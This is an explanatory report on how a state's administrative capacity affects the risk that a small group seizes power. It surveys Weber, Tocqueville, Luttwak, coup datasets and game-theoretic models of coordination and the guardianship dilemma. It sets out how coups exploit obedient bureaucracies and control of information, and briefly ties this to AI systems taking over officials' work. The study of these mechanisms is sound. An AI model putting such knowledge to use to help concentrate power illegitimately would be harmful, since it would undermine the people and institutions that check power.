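# State administrative capacity and the risk that a small group seizes power

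## What administrative capacity is, and what it means to seize an institution

A state's administrative capacity is its ability to carry out decisions through its civil service: to assess and collect taxes, pay pensions, register land and run a census. This ability depends on obedience. A government can collect an income tax because thousands of officials follow the tax code and their superiors' orders, mostly without asking why. Anyone who takes over the government, whether a general who takes the presidency by force or a president who refuses to leave office, doesn't need to build a tax service, because one already exists and its staff will probably keep following orders.

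One view is that a capable, centralised civil service makes a state easier for a small group to capture, because officials who reliably carry out orders will do so for new rulers too. Another is that it makes capture harder, because officials who obey rules rather than persons will refuse anyone who has no lawful claim to command them. Each view could hold for some states or some ways of taking power, and much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "capable".

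Political scientists have no settled account of why people inside a state obey. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) open *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, a statistical study of the causes of coups, with a remark by the political scientist Adam Przeworski: "I have often wondered why people with guns ever obey people without them." He added that he thought we still do not know.

### The terms, and one example

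Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience*, define state capacity as the state's power to achieve the outcomes it intends, and divide it into coercive and administrative capacity. Coercive capacity is the ability to control territory and deploy force. Administrative capacity, in their usage, includes hiring and promoting officials on merit rather than political or personal ties, applying policy impartially, and enforcing the law predictably.

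Centralisation is the degree to which an administration's decisions and orders go through one place or office. Impersonal authority attaches to an office or a rule, so officials obey whoever holds the office. Discretion is an official's freedom to decide whether and how to carry out an order.

Suppose an office pays out state pensions, and a new minister orders it to stop paying everyone in one district. If the office is centralised, one instruction to one database is enough. If thirty regional branches each hold their own funds and records, the minister needs the district's branch to cooperate. Where authority is impersonal, staff follow her instructions because she holds the post, even if they preferred the last minister. A clerk with discretion can ask which statute allows the stoppage and hold the file until someone answers.

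The example also shows that "impersonal authority" is ambiguous, because it can mean the authority of an office or of a rule, and the two can conflict. If the minister holds her post lawfully but no law permits her order, officials who defer to the office would stop the payments, while those who defer to the rule would continue them. If she had instead taken the ministry by force last night and ordered only that pensions be paid as usual, rule-following officials might well comply, since the pensioners have a legal right to the money. Even scrupulous officials would then be helping her by keeping the state running, which is much of what a usurper needs in the first weeks.

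### Efficiency, centralisation and adherence to rules

Three properties of an administration can vary separately, though writers on this subject often treat them as one. Efficiency is how quickly, accurately and widely officials can carry out a decision. Centralisation concerns how many people have to agree before officials carry it out. Adherence to rules concerns which decisions officials will carry out at all.

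A state can be efficient, rule-abiding or centralised without being all three. A ruler can staff a ministry with loyal, talented people who work fast and ignore the law. A country can send every decision to the president's desk and then wait months for a signature, which makes it centralised but very inefficient. A federation can have scrupulous, competent agencies with no single point of command. The claim that obedient officials are easy to capture rests mostly on efficiency and centralisation, since these determine how much a small group gains from controlling the top and how few people it has to win over. The opposite claim rests almost entirely on adherence to rules. Knowing that a state has a strong bureaucracy is therefore not enough to support either conclusion without knowing which of these qualities it has.

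The standard measures make the problem worse. Kelemen and Knutsen summarise work that relies mainly on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that gathers ratings from several thousand country experts. The researchers capture administrative capacity with four indicators:

- whether the state appoints officials for skill and merit or for personal and political connections
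- whether public administration is rigorous and impartial
- how much bribery and embezzlement goes on in the public sector
- whether laws are clear and stable, and whether the state enforces them predictably

None of these covers how many payments an office can stop in a day or whether command is centralised. The word "rigorous" comes closest to efficiency. A high score therefore indicates a lot about adherence to rules, less about efficiency, and almost nothing about centralisation. A statistical finding that "administrative capacity" protects democracies is mostly about honest, impartial officials. It does not show what a fast, centralised administration would do if its staff were less scrupulous.

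The same researchers measure coercive capacity by the share of territory the state effectively controls and the number of military personnel per capita. These measures are even cruder for this report's purposes, because the number of soldiers doesn't show whom they would obey in a crisis.

### Ways of taking and keeping power

A group seizes an institution when it gets the people in it to act on the group's orders. Holding the building is neither necessary nor sufficient. In December 2025, about a dozen plotters in Benin captured the national television station and broadcast from it, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage, but too few others joined them and the coup failed. *Benin's failed coup*, an analysis in Modern Ghana by the scholar who maintains the Colpus dataset of coups, attributes the failure largely to military intervention by Nigeria and the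 West African bloc Ecowas, after which any soldiers who were waiting to see who would win concluded that the loyalists would. That is an inference about what the soldiers were thinking, and the author concedes that details were scant.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) gives the most widely used definition of a coup: an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive.

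A coup attempt has to target the chief executive, so a police revolt over food rations in Nepal is a mutiny, and the pressure that forced out Argentina's cabinet in 1959 does not count because the president stayed. The perpetrators have to come from inside the state, which is close to the strategist Edward Luttwak's requirement that they be a segment of the state apparatus. This rules out revolutions and foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian campaign that removed Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979. Powell and Thyne insist on including civilians because civilian members of a government sometimes start an attempt alone and then find that the army will not follow, as happened to Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia in 1962. A list that admitted only soldiers would miss such failures and make coups look more successful than they are. An attempt does not have to be violent to count. Plots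 and rumours are excluded, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting leader to stay in office or take powers the constitution denies them. Powell and Thyne did not count 52 such events as coups, because a leader who takes extra power is not unseating the executive. Executive aggrandisement is a slower process in which an elected government weakens the checks on itself, often through legal channels, while keeping up the appearance of a working democracy.

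Any of these methods may or may not lead to entrenchment, which means making one's hold on power hard to reverse. The officers who seized power in Mauritania's 2005 coup did not entrench themselves. They held elections and barred members of the military from standing. An elected government can entrench itself by capturing the courts and the election commission, without any identifiable day on which power changed hands.

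In a coup, officials must decide, often within hours, who is in charge. Those who follow rules have a fairly clear answer, at least until the new rulers look permanent. In executive aggrandisement, officials receive small orders through the normal chain of command from an elected superior, often backed by a new statute. Following rules could help more here than in a coup if officials notice that an order breaks the law and say so, but it could help less once the government has rewritten the law.

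### The record

Powell and Thyne built their list by merging fourteen earlier datasets and discarding roughly 800 alleged coups that they could not verify or that did not meet their definition. The final list contains 457 attempts in 94 countries from 1950 to 2010, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plot that deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 counts as a failure.

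Africa had 169 of these attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. The gap between Europe and Africa is consistent with capable administrations resisting capture, but the raw counts cannot establish this because European states also differed in wealth, age and much else. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with twelve successful coups in 1963 and another twelve in 1966, and then declined unevenly.

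The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) gives the newest total under this definition, citing Powell and Thyne for more than 490 failed and successful coups from 1950 to July 2026. The total up to 2010 was 457, so there have been roughly two a year since then, compared with seven or eight a year before. The comparison is approximate because the two scholars keep revising past entries. About half of the coups since 1950 have succeeded, based on *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study that draws on their data and reports 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024.

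The latest addition to Powell and Thyne's dataset shows how much the count of coup attempts depends on classification. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's ruling junta across the capital for several hours. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) describes this as an apparent attempt to seize power. The regime called it a mutiny, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Angriffe im Niger* (2026), although the defence ministry also said that the attackers had struck the presidential palace. Powell and Thyne provisionally entered it as a coup attempt and announced that substantial revisions to the whole dataset would follow within weeks.

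Other datasets define coups differently. The largest, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Of the coups that were attempted, 54% succeeded. The total is high partly because the Cline Center includes plots and self-coups. It also restored 66 events after reviewing those that Powell and Thyne had rejected. It classes the assault on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 as an attempted "auto-coup", which Powell and Thyne's definition excludes. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2019) requires a forceful seizure of power by a faction of the ruling or political elite that substantially changes both the leadership and its policies.

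*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six coup datasets. Based on the datasets' counts, the share of coup attempts that succeeded ranges from about 40% (Marshall and Marshall) to about 51%. Datasets with similar totals can also differ on which events they include. The paper's own list for 1950 to 2017 has 477 military coups and attempts, close to Powell and Thyne's 475, but it drops 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and adds 37 others.

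Plotters choose their moment, and most of those who expect officers and officials to refuse them never try. A success rate near one half among attempts therefore does not mean that a small group has an even chance of taking a given state. If a rule-bound administration deters plotters, it reduces the number of attempts, which the success rate does not measure.

Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) report in *Coup leaders* that soldiers lead most coups, civilians lead only a small number, and high-ranking officers form the largest group of leaders. Albrecht and colleagues classify plotters by closeness to political power instead of by rank. They found that political outsiders in the armed forces led 286 of the 477 attempts, but that attempts by insiders at the top were much more likely to succeed. Insiders may succeed more often because they already command people who are used to obeying them,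 or because they know better who will join them. The counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Coups are also no longer the usual way democracies end. In the 1960s and 1970s, military officers and others outside the government brought down many democracies. Kelemen and Knutsen write that incumbents, often led by the president or prime minister, caused most of the recent breakdowns. They report that high administrative capacity lowers the risk of breakdowns caused by incumbents but not of those caused by outsiders. The best-known coup counts therefore leave out most of what now threatens democracies. They also include many events, like the fighting in Niger, in which one group of soldiers tried to displace another in a country that was not a democracy.

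### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers have studied the question in several ways. Classic theorists of bureaucracy and of the coup propose mechanisms, which are reasons why officials might obey or refuse a usurper. Formal modellers work out how many people must cooperate under stated assumptions, but a model cannot establish that real officials meet them. Cross-national statistics give average patterns over many countries and decades. They call for some caution, because when Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups in more than three million regressions, most did not hold up, though slow growth, earlier coups and other political violence did. They add that a factor that fails such a severe test may still matter. Historical data on what obedient administrations carried out provide evidence about the harm that capacity can do in the wrong hands. Case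 histories follow particular officials as they decide, but historians write up the dramatic cases and skip the quiet ones. Experiments and surveys isolate obedience from other factors, usually with far less at stake than in a coup. Tests of AI systems examine obedience in software that could take over officials' work, and records of governments' present use of AI indicate how much of that work has actually moved to software. Arguments about far more capable AI go beyond any record, so their strength depends on their premises.

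## The classic argument that an obedient bureaucracy can be captured

In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1921 and 1922, the German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known reason to think that a small group could take over a modern civil service intact. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) explains that the civil service he describes is an ideal type, a model of hierarchical, professional, rule-bound and impersonal officialdom. Weber warned that pure cases are rare in history.

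### Weber on officials and their masters

Weber thought people obey rulers partly out of habit and self-interest, but that these motives are too unreliable to sustain a system of rule by themselves, so rulers also cultivate a belief in their right to command. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a translation of part of *Economy and Society*, he distinguishes three forms of this belief. Under traditional authority, people are loyal to a chief whose position rests on custom. Under charismatic authority, they follow a person they consider extraordinary. Under legal authority, they obey enacted rules, and they obey a superior only because the rules put that person in charge of something.

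Legal authority in its purest form works through a bureaucracy. Weber's chapter "Bureaucracy" in *Economy and Society* lists its features. Each office has a fixed area of competence, and rules set out which orders its holder may give and what force may back them. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and officials keep written files. Officials are trained, salaried and full-time, and they expect a career. When one leaves, a superior appoints a successor and the office carries on. Unlike a vassal, who was loyal to his lord, an official is loyal to the purpose of the office.

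Officials also own none of the resources they work with. Weber contrasts them with earlier administrators who lived off the taxes or lands they managed, and who tended to take more for themselves whenever the ruler's power weakened. A usurper who overthrew such a ruler would have had to bargain with each administrator for revenue. A modern tax inspector has no revenue of his own to withhold, because the building, the records and the money belong to the state. Whoever controls the central government controls them, along with the inspector's salary and pension.

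Officials also obey out of habit. Weber defines discipline as the probability that a group will obey a command promptly and automatically because it is used to doing so. He thought followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin were naive to hope that destroying public documents would end domination, because officials and citizens would keep following the rules they were used to even without the documents.

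Weber concluded that such a bureaucracy is "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it". An enemy who occupies the country need only change the top officials, because everyone, the enemy included, has a vital interest in keeping the administration running. He also concluded that coups would take the place of revolutions, as he thought France had shown. A government with the telegraph and a rationally organised staff is very hard to replace with something entirely new, so people who want power take over the existing apparatus instead.

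Weber's evidence is thin. The one episode he describes is the resignation of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who was surprised that the ministers he had made wholly dependent on him carried on as if one replaceable figure had left. But the change of chancellor was lawful, so the episode shows that officials will transfer their obedience from one lawful superior to the next, not that they will obey someone who seizes power. Weber names no occupied country as an example. His claim that every successful change of regime in France had been a coup is also hard to reconcile with Luttwak's *What Is the Coup d'État?*, which counts two revolutions and two regimes that collapsed after military defeat in the nineteenth century.

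Weber also thought that non-specialists could control a bureaucracy only to a very limited degree. In the long run, he argued, the trained permanent official is more likely to get his way than the minister. On his account, a usurper easily gains only the routine work of the state. A colonel who installs himself as finance minister and wants the ministry to do something it has never done needs people who know the procedures and are willing to adapt them.

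### Tocqueville on Paris

Weber says little about where a usurper has to be. Two generations earlier, the French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville had argued that centralisation had made Paris the master of France, so that whoever seized the capital controlled the country. He made this argument in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), whose English version is titled *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*.

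Tocqueville attributed Paris's power over France to the form of government, because the city's size could not explain it. London was very large and had never ruled Britain. New York in his day had as many inhabitants as Paris in 1789, yet no American imagined that New Yorkers could decide the fate of the Union. Paris itself had held a similar share of the kingdom's people during the sixteenth-century wars of religion, when it had no decisive power. The monarchy had since drawn public business into the capital while local liberties died out.

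Centralisation in this sense covers more than a chain of command. Tocqueville relies on the English traveller Arthur Young, who left Paris shortly before the fall of the Bastille. Young found that printers in Paris had published as many as 92 political pamphlets in a week. In the provinces he found few pamphlets and no newspapers, and when he asked townspeople what they meant to do, they said they had to wait and see what Paris did. Soon afterwards the Constituent Assembly abolished the ancient provinces and divided the country into 83 districts, with an ease that astonished Tocqueville.

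A group that held Paris could therefore send orders down the administrative hierarchy, as in Weber's account, and no provincial institution had the standing to organise a refusal. This lack of rivals would have helped a usurper even if officials had not been especially obedient. The comparison covers only three countries, which differed in much besides centralisation, so it makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how large the effect is.

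Tocqueville also gives a reason to doubt that centralisation leads to permanent power. He argues that it contributed greatly to the overthrow of every French government of the previous forty years. Centralisation made France easy to seize through its exposed capital, but each new set of rulers inherited the same weakness, which made power hard to keep.

It also favoured crowds, not only plotters inside the state. A crowd took Paris in 1789, and Tocqueville estimated that the number of artisans there had more than doubled in sixty years while the city's population grew by barely a third, though he distrusted the statistics of the period. This counts against Weber's prediction that bureaucracy would leave room only for coups. Another of Tocqueville's chapters, *The Administrative Habits of France Before the Revolution*, supports Weber on a different point. Tocqueville was struck by how closely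 the letters of the old monarchy's provincial administrators resembled those of officials in his own time, which suggests that the administration's habits had survived the changes of ruler in between.

### Luttwak's three kinds of state

Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a handbook first published in 1968 and revised in 2016, combines obedience and centralisation in one argument and adds an exception.

The argument starts from the difference between state employees and a ruler's personal servants. Where officials serve the ruler personally, Luttwak writes, an illegal seizure of power has to be a palace revolution, in which insiders such as the commander of the guard kill, capture or manipulate the ruler. Where there is a professional civil service and a standing army, plotters can work from outside the government but inside the state. They have to detach the permanent staff from the political leadership,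 and they usually fail where party, ethnicity or tradition ties the two together.

Some rulers have kept such ties on purpose. The Manchu emperors employed Han Chinese at every level of the civil service but reserved the key posts in the army and the high magistracy for descendants of the Jurchens who came to China with the dynasty's founders. The Saudi monarchy counterbalances its army of some 100,000 with a National Guard of about 125,000, whose members are at least nominally Bedouin followers of the royal house. These arrangements protect the ruler by making the state less like Weber's model. On Luttwak's argument, merit recruitment removes a protection against coups because it weakens personal ties.

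A large administration can reach even minimal efficiency only by dividing its work among departments, each with a chain of command and standard procedures. Officials carry out an order if it comes from the appropriate source at the appropriate level, and discipline makes this pattern more rigid in the army, the police and the security services. The state therefore behaves to some extent like a machine, and Luttwak thinks a coup exploits this both during and after the takeover. The plotters use the part of the state they control to gain command of the rest, and that command is useful afterwards only if officials there still follow orders.

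Luttwak thought a coup required more than an obedient bureaucracy. Kirkus Reviews' *Coup d'Etat*, a 1969 review of the first American edition, lists his preconditions as economic backwardness, political participation limited to a few, centralised government and substantial freedom from foreign control. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, a review of the same edition, describes the centralisation requirement as the need for a seat of power that plotters can seize. It adds that the preconditions usually rule out federations, healthy democracies and client states with a foreign protector.

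Luttwak then sorts states by their bureaucracies. In a few, the bureaucracy is so small and so closely tied to the leadership that it leaves no room for a coup. He suggests that Botswana, Lesotho and Swaziland may be examples. Most states have a large but unsophisticated bureaucracy, and he considers these highly vulnerable to anyone who can identify and seize the right levers. In the most advanced countries, officials judge whether an order is proper before they carry it out, which makes a coup very difficult.

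If these are stages in the growth of administrative capacity, the risk of a coup first rises with capacity and then falls, which would look like a hump on a graph. Luttwak draws no such graph, and the shape depends on two changes happening in a particular order. Suppose that the officials who comply with a usurper are those who obey the office rather than the old ruler, and who do not ask how its new occupant got there. Some invented figures show the effect:

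| Kind of apparatus | Officials who obey the office | Share of those who question the claimant | Officials who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, tied to the ruler | 10% | none | 10% |
| Large, unsophisticated | 90% | one fifth | 72% |
| Advanced | 95% | four fifths | 19% |

The hump appears because impersonal obedience spreads well before independent judgement does. If officials acquired both at the same time, perhaps because the same legal training taught both, the risk in the middle would be much lower and the hump might disappear.

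Luttwak offers little evidence for this order of events. Officials who become faster and better organised do not necessarily become more willing to question orders. The countries he calls advanced were also rich and had wide political participation, so his own preconditions could explain why they had few coups even if their officials never questioned orders. The low-risk end is also doubtful, because Lesotho's army overthrew its government in 1986.

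The reasoning is also circular if an observer calls a bureaucracy sophisticated only after its officials have refused a usurper, because then no case could count against the theory. A fair test would measure how ready officials are to judge orders before any coup occurs. Merit recruitment is a poor substitute for that measure because it loosens officials' ties to the ruler and may also strengthen their adherence to rules, and on this theory those two changes have opposite effects. Finally, the 2016 edition of Luttwak's handbook considers the vulnerability of stable democracies after prolonged economic distress, so he does not seem to regard the advanced states as permanently safe.

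### Who counts as the lawful holder

Luttwak's argument depends on whom officials accept as the "appropriate source" of an order. Weber's definition of legal authority is stricter on this point than his remark about occupiers suggests. Under his definition, officials owe obedience to the impersonal legal order, and to a superior only when the command is formally legal and falls within the powers of the superior's post. A general who has just arrested the minister holds no post in the ministry, so officials owe him no obedience. The more seriously they take the rules, the clearer this should be to them.

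Officials who obey whoever holds an office still have to know who holds it. In ordinary times, a letter of appointment settles this. In a coup, the plotters claim the office for themselves, and officials have to decide whether to believe them. The same civil servants, with the same training and scruples, could therefore obey in one coup and refuse in another.

Whether officials obey depends largely on what they know. A ministry's most senior official, who has watched soldiers take the minister away, knows that the replacement has no right to be there. A clerk four levels down receives an instruction from his usual supervisor on the usual form and has no sign that anything is wrong, so he follows the rule correctly on false information. Time summarises Luttwak as saying that a bureaucrat whose immediate superior the plotters have subverted tends to obey blindly, even when the orders serve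 to topple his own government. This can happen without cowardice or disloyalty among the lower ranks. Few people are therefore able to refuse in the first hours, and they are the top officials whom Weber's occupier would replace. Refusal is easier when a rival with a better claim is still giving orders, as the legal government was when officials in Berlin resisted the Kapp Putsch of 1920.

Bureaucratic procedure cannot settle who rightfully heads the state. Weber notes that superiors appoint ordinary officials for their qualifications, but that the supreme chief holds his position through appropriation, election or designation as successor. When two people claim that position, officials need a constitution or a court to decide between them, and plotters may have silenced the court.

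Officials' views about who may properly give them orders can also change over time. Weber allows that rulers may impose legal norms as well as establish them by agreement, and he treats legitimacy as a fact about what people believe and how they act. Officials who thought a junta criminal in its first week may come to accept it as the appropriate source of orders after it has issued decrees, had judges apply them and paid salaries for a year. Others may obey without ever accepting it. Weber recognises that people also submit out of self-interest or because they see no acceptable alternative, and both reasons apply to an official who depends on the post for a living.

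Ruth First, a South African writer who studied African coups, describes the army and the civil service together as a "reserve authority", the last resort of a political system that can no longer contain its conflicts. On that view, senior officials may take part in a takeover for their own reasons. Naunihal Singh's rival account, in which soldiers back whichever side they expect to win, also implies that they rarely obey automatically. If either account is right, the comparison with a machine fits the lower ranks better than the people whose choices decide a coup.

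A leader who already holds office lawfully avoids most of these problems, because nobody disputes that he is the appropriate source of orders. Officials who would refuse a usurper because he has no right to the office cannot refuse an elected president on that ground when he attempts a self-coup. They can rely only on Weber's other conditions, that each command be legal and within the powers of the post. To apply those conditions, officials must judge the order itself, as Luttwak believes they do in the most advanced countries.

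## Formal models of who must cooperate in a coup

Weber and Luttwak focused mostly on how an official responds to an order. In a coup, many people have to choose within hours, and what each does depends partly on what he thinks the others will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A modeller lists the people involved, their options and what each outcome is worth to them. He then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only his own. Such models are more useful for identifying which facts about an army or a civil service matter than for estimating how likely a coup is.

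### Officers who join the side they expect to win

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. Singh rejects both the view that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the view that it is like an election, in which each officer backs the side he prefers. In a review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They felt that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers forced them to choose the likely winner.

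Singh instead proposes coordination theory, in which officers join the side they expect other officers to join. Both sides want to avoid a civil war inside the army, and an officer who guesses wrong may be imprisoned or executed.

In a simple example with invented payoffs, joining a coup is worth +4 to an officer if it succeeds and −6 if it fails, while staying out is worth 0. If he thinks the chance of success is *p*, his expected payoff from joining is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6. He joins only if this is positive, which requires *p* to be above 0.6.

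Now suppose there are ten such officers and the coup succeeds if at least six join. If everyone expects the others to join, each officer expects to gain 4 by joining, so all ten join and the coup succeeds. If everyone expects the others to stay out, each officer expects to lose 6 by joining, so nobody joins. Both outcomes are stable because the officers act as everyone expected, and either can occur with the same opinion of the government among the officers.

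A modest change in beliefs can move the group from one outcome to the other. Suppose a coup will succeed with an officer's help if at least five of his nine colleagues also join, and he thinks each has an independent 50% chance of joining. The coup's chance of success with his help is then 50%, which is too low for him to join. If he raises his estimate for each colleague to 60%, the chance of success rises to 73%, and he joins. He switches when his estimate for each colleague reaches about 54%.

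This is why both sides in a coup fight over information. Singh emphasizes radio and television stations because a broadcast reaches all the undecided officers at once, and each knows that the others have heard it. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains how a tenth of an army could prevail on this theory even if most of the rest opposed it. The opponents don't know how many they are, and finding out is dangerous because it means admitting disloyalty to what may be the new government, so they stay silent and appear to consent. In the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. On Singh's account, Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey and called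 off the attack on the parliament.

Singh also argues that senior generals have the connections and influence to shape what other officers believe. Albrecht and colleagues found that insiders at the top succeed more often. Singh's argument would help explain this, but so would habitual obedience.

The 60% threshold depends on the payoffs. Staying out may not be safe, because a successful junta might punish officers who did not help. If an officer who stays out loses 3 when the coup succeeds, the threshold falls to 46%, and an officer who gives the coup a 50% chance of success now joins. A larger loss from joining a failed coup raises the threshold. If that loss is 16 instead of 6, and staying out is again safe, the threshold is 80%.

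Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, argue that tanks and armoured vehicles make a failed coup more damaging, because a fight between armoured units would be so destructive. Using data from 1979 onwards, they estimate that the yearly chance of a coup attempt falls from 3.5% to 1.8% as the number of armoured vehicles per soldier rises from low to fairly high. This fits coordination theory, but coup attempts may also be rarer because officers with modern equipment are more content. The researchers controlled for military spending, which only partly rules out that explanation.

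Orbach finds Singh's theory useful but thinks he takes it too far. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his dataset starts in 1950, so it excludes the European and Asian coups of the interwar years. Orbach also thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. When junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers considered joining them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive, and the plot collapsed once it was clear he had survived. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels took a major television station and announced their victory, but the president addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

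The Turkish case is strong evidence against Singh's claims that street protests do not matter and that holding the main station is crucial. It is weaker evidence against coordination theory itself, since both sides were still trying to convince people they were winning. The German and Japanese cases suggest that ideology matters partly because it helps officers anticipate what other officers will do. A Japanese officer with private doubts about the emperor could still predict how his colleagues would react to an imperial order. A constitution could have the same effect in a country where officers believe their colleagues take it seriously.

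Officers who follow rules can therefore prevent a coup partly by discouraging others. In the game above, suppose everyone knows that four of the ten officers would refuse any unlawful order. The coup then needs all of the other six. One of the six should join only if he thinks each of the remaining five is at least 90% likely to join, compared with 54% before. But if the four don't let the others know they would refuse, the threshold stays at 54%, and the others may start a coup that fails because too few join.

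### The guardianship dilemma

Singh's theory starts when a coup is already under way. Other models address why a ruler would create a force that could overthrow the government. Besley and Robinson (2010) note in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* that rulers who want a monopoly of violence have to build an effective army and control it. A force strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to take it over, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

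A ruler can buy the army's loyalty only if soldiers believe the money will keep coming. In Besley and Robinson's model, severe conflict over public spending can make it impossible for the ruler to credibly promise enough pay. The ruler then keeps the army too small to stage a coup, even though this leaves the country less well defended.

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2007) models a rich elite facing demands for democracy. The elite can allow democracy or build a repressive military, which in this model includes the secret police and other law enforcement. If it builds one, it can pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or pay them less and accept the risk of a coup. If democracy comes anyway, the new government inherits the military but does not need it for repression. Soldiers expect the government to cut the army as soon as it can, so they do not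 believe promises of future pay and have a reason to stage a coup before the cuts happen. In this model, coercive capacity built by one regime therefore endangers the next. Valuable natural resources make coups against democracies more likely because whoever takes power gets the revenue.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, find gaps in both arguments. They argue that Besley and Robinson's model cannot explain why coups happen, because the ruler in it always avoids one. They also doubt that a new democracy's promises to its army would be worthless, because no government can disband an army overnight and the continuing threat of a coup gives the government a good reason to keep paying the soldiers.

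Their main objection is that the usual statement of the dilemma leaves out what happens after a coup. A general who overthrows the ruler still has to face the ruler's enemies. In their model, each side's chance of winning a fight is its strength divided by the two sides' combined strength. Ruling personally is worth 1 to the general, and losing is worth 0. For their graphs, they assume that serving a ruler who survives is worth 0.25 and that attempting a coup lowers the general's utility by 0.30.

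Suppose the general's army is four times as strong as the ruler's own guard. He would beat the guard 80% of the time. Whether he tries depends on the strength of the outside enemy:

| General's choice | Enemy as strong as the guard | Enemy four times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay loyal | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| Attempt a coup | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10 |

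The general rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong, because a strong enemy makes him less likely to live to enjoy power. A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can therefore choose an army that will stay loyal. Against the weak enemy, she would prefer an army three times as strong as her guard, but the general would use it against her, so she stops at about 2.2 times. This prevents a coup but leaves the country less well defended.

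The ruler is at risk when the general knows more about the enemy than she does. She may give him a large army because she thinks the enemy is probably strong, and if he knows it is weak, he will use the army to overthrow her. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, not the threats themselves, raises the risk of a coup. They point out that other researchers found fewer coups during wars, when the ruler and the general can both see how serious the threat is, though those researchers explain the pattern differently.

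This objection narrows the dilemma but doesn't remove it, since the ruler often stays safe only by weakening the country's defences. The model also has a single general whose army obeys all his orders, so it assumes an answer to Singh's question of whether other officers will go along. McMahon and Slantchev say that it is not a general model of coups.

An army can also bring down a ruler by declining to put down an uprising. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler. The same reasoning could apply to career civil servants who expect the next government to keep them on. They have little to gain from either helping a usurper seize power or taking risks to stop one.

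Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels last so long partly because years of fighting together lead commanders to believe the leader's offer to share power. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2015), in *Guarding the Guardians*, reach a similar conclusion about law. In their model, self-interested rulers can commit to respecting people's rights only if they share power, because more people then benefit from the existing order and want to defend it.

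### Loyal or competent subordinates

A ruler can also try to stay safe by choosing subordinates carefully. Gehlbach writes in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a competent vizier is better at judging how dangerous the ruler's enemies are, and therefore when betrayal would benefit him. A mediocre one is easier and cheaper to keep loyal. The ruler does not hire a complete fool, because a fool would waste resources on enemies who pose little danger. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called this a "toy model" and warned that such models are often impractical for precise forecasts.

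McMahon and Slantchev disagree that rulers should prefer mediocre generals. In their model, an able general costs no more than a bad one, but troops are expensive, so a ruler does better with an able general and a smaller army than with a bad general and a larger one.

Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of competence. If competence is skill at fighting, a ruler can offset it by giving a general fewer troops. If it is skill at judging when the ruler is vulnerable, a smaller army helps only partly, because a general too weak to seize power himself can still choose not to resist someone else's coup. An able finance minister poses this second kind of danger. He commands no troops, but he may be the first to notice that the government cannot pay its soldiers.

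Other models give different reasons for the same trade-off. In Zakharov's (2016) *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, capable subordinates have less reason to protect the present ruler because they have better prospects than others under a new one. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression raises the stakes for a ruler, who then values loyalty more and competence less, and so makes worse decisions.

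Gehlbach and two co-authors are working on a model in which a ruler's deputy may seize power. They find that a weak ruler may do best with no deputy, as with Idi Amin in Uganda. Most rulers choose a deputy of middling ability, but a very capable ruler can risk appointing a very capable one, as Kemal Atatürk could in Turkey. These historical examples illustrate the model but do not test it.

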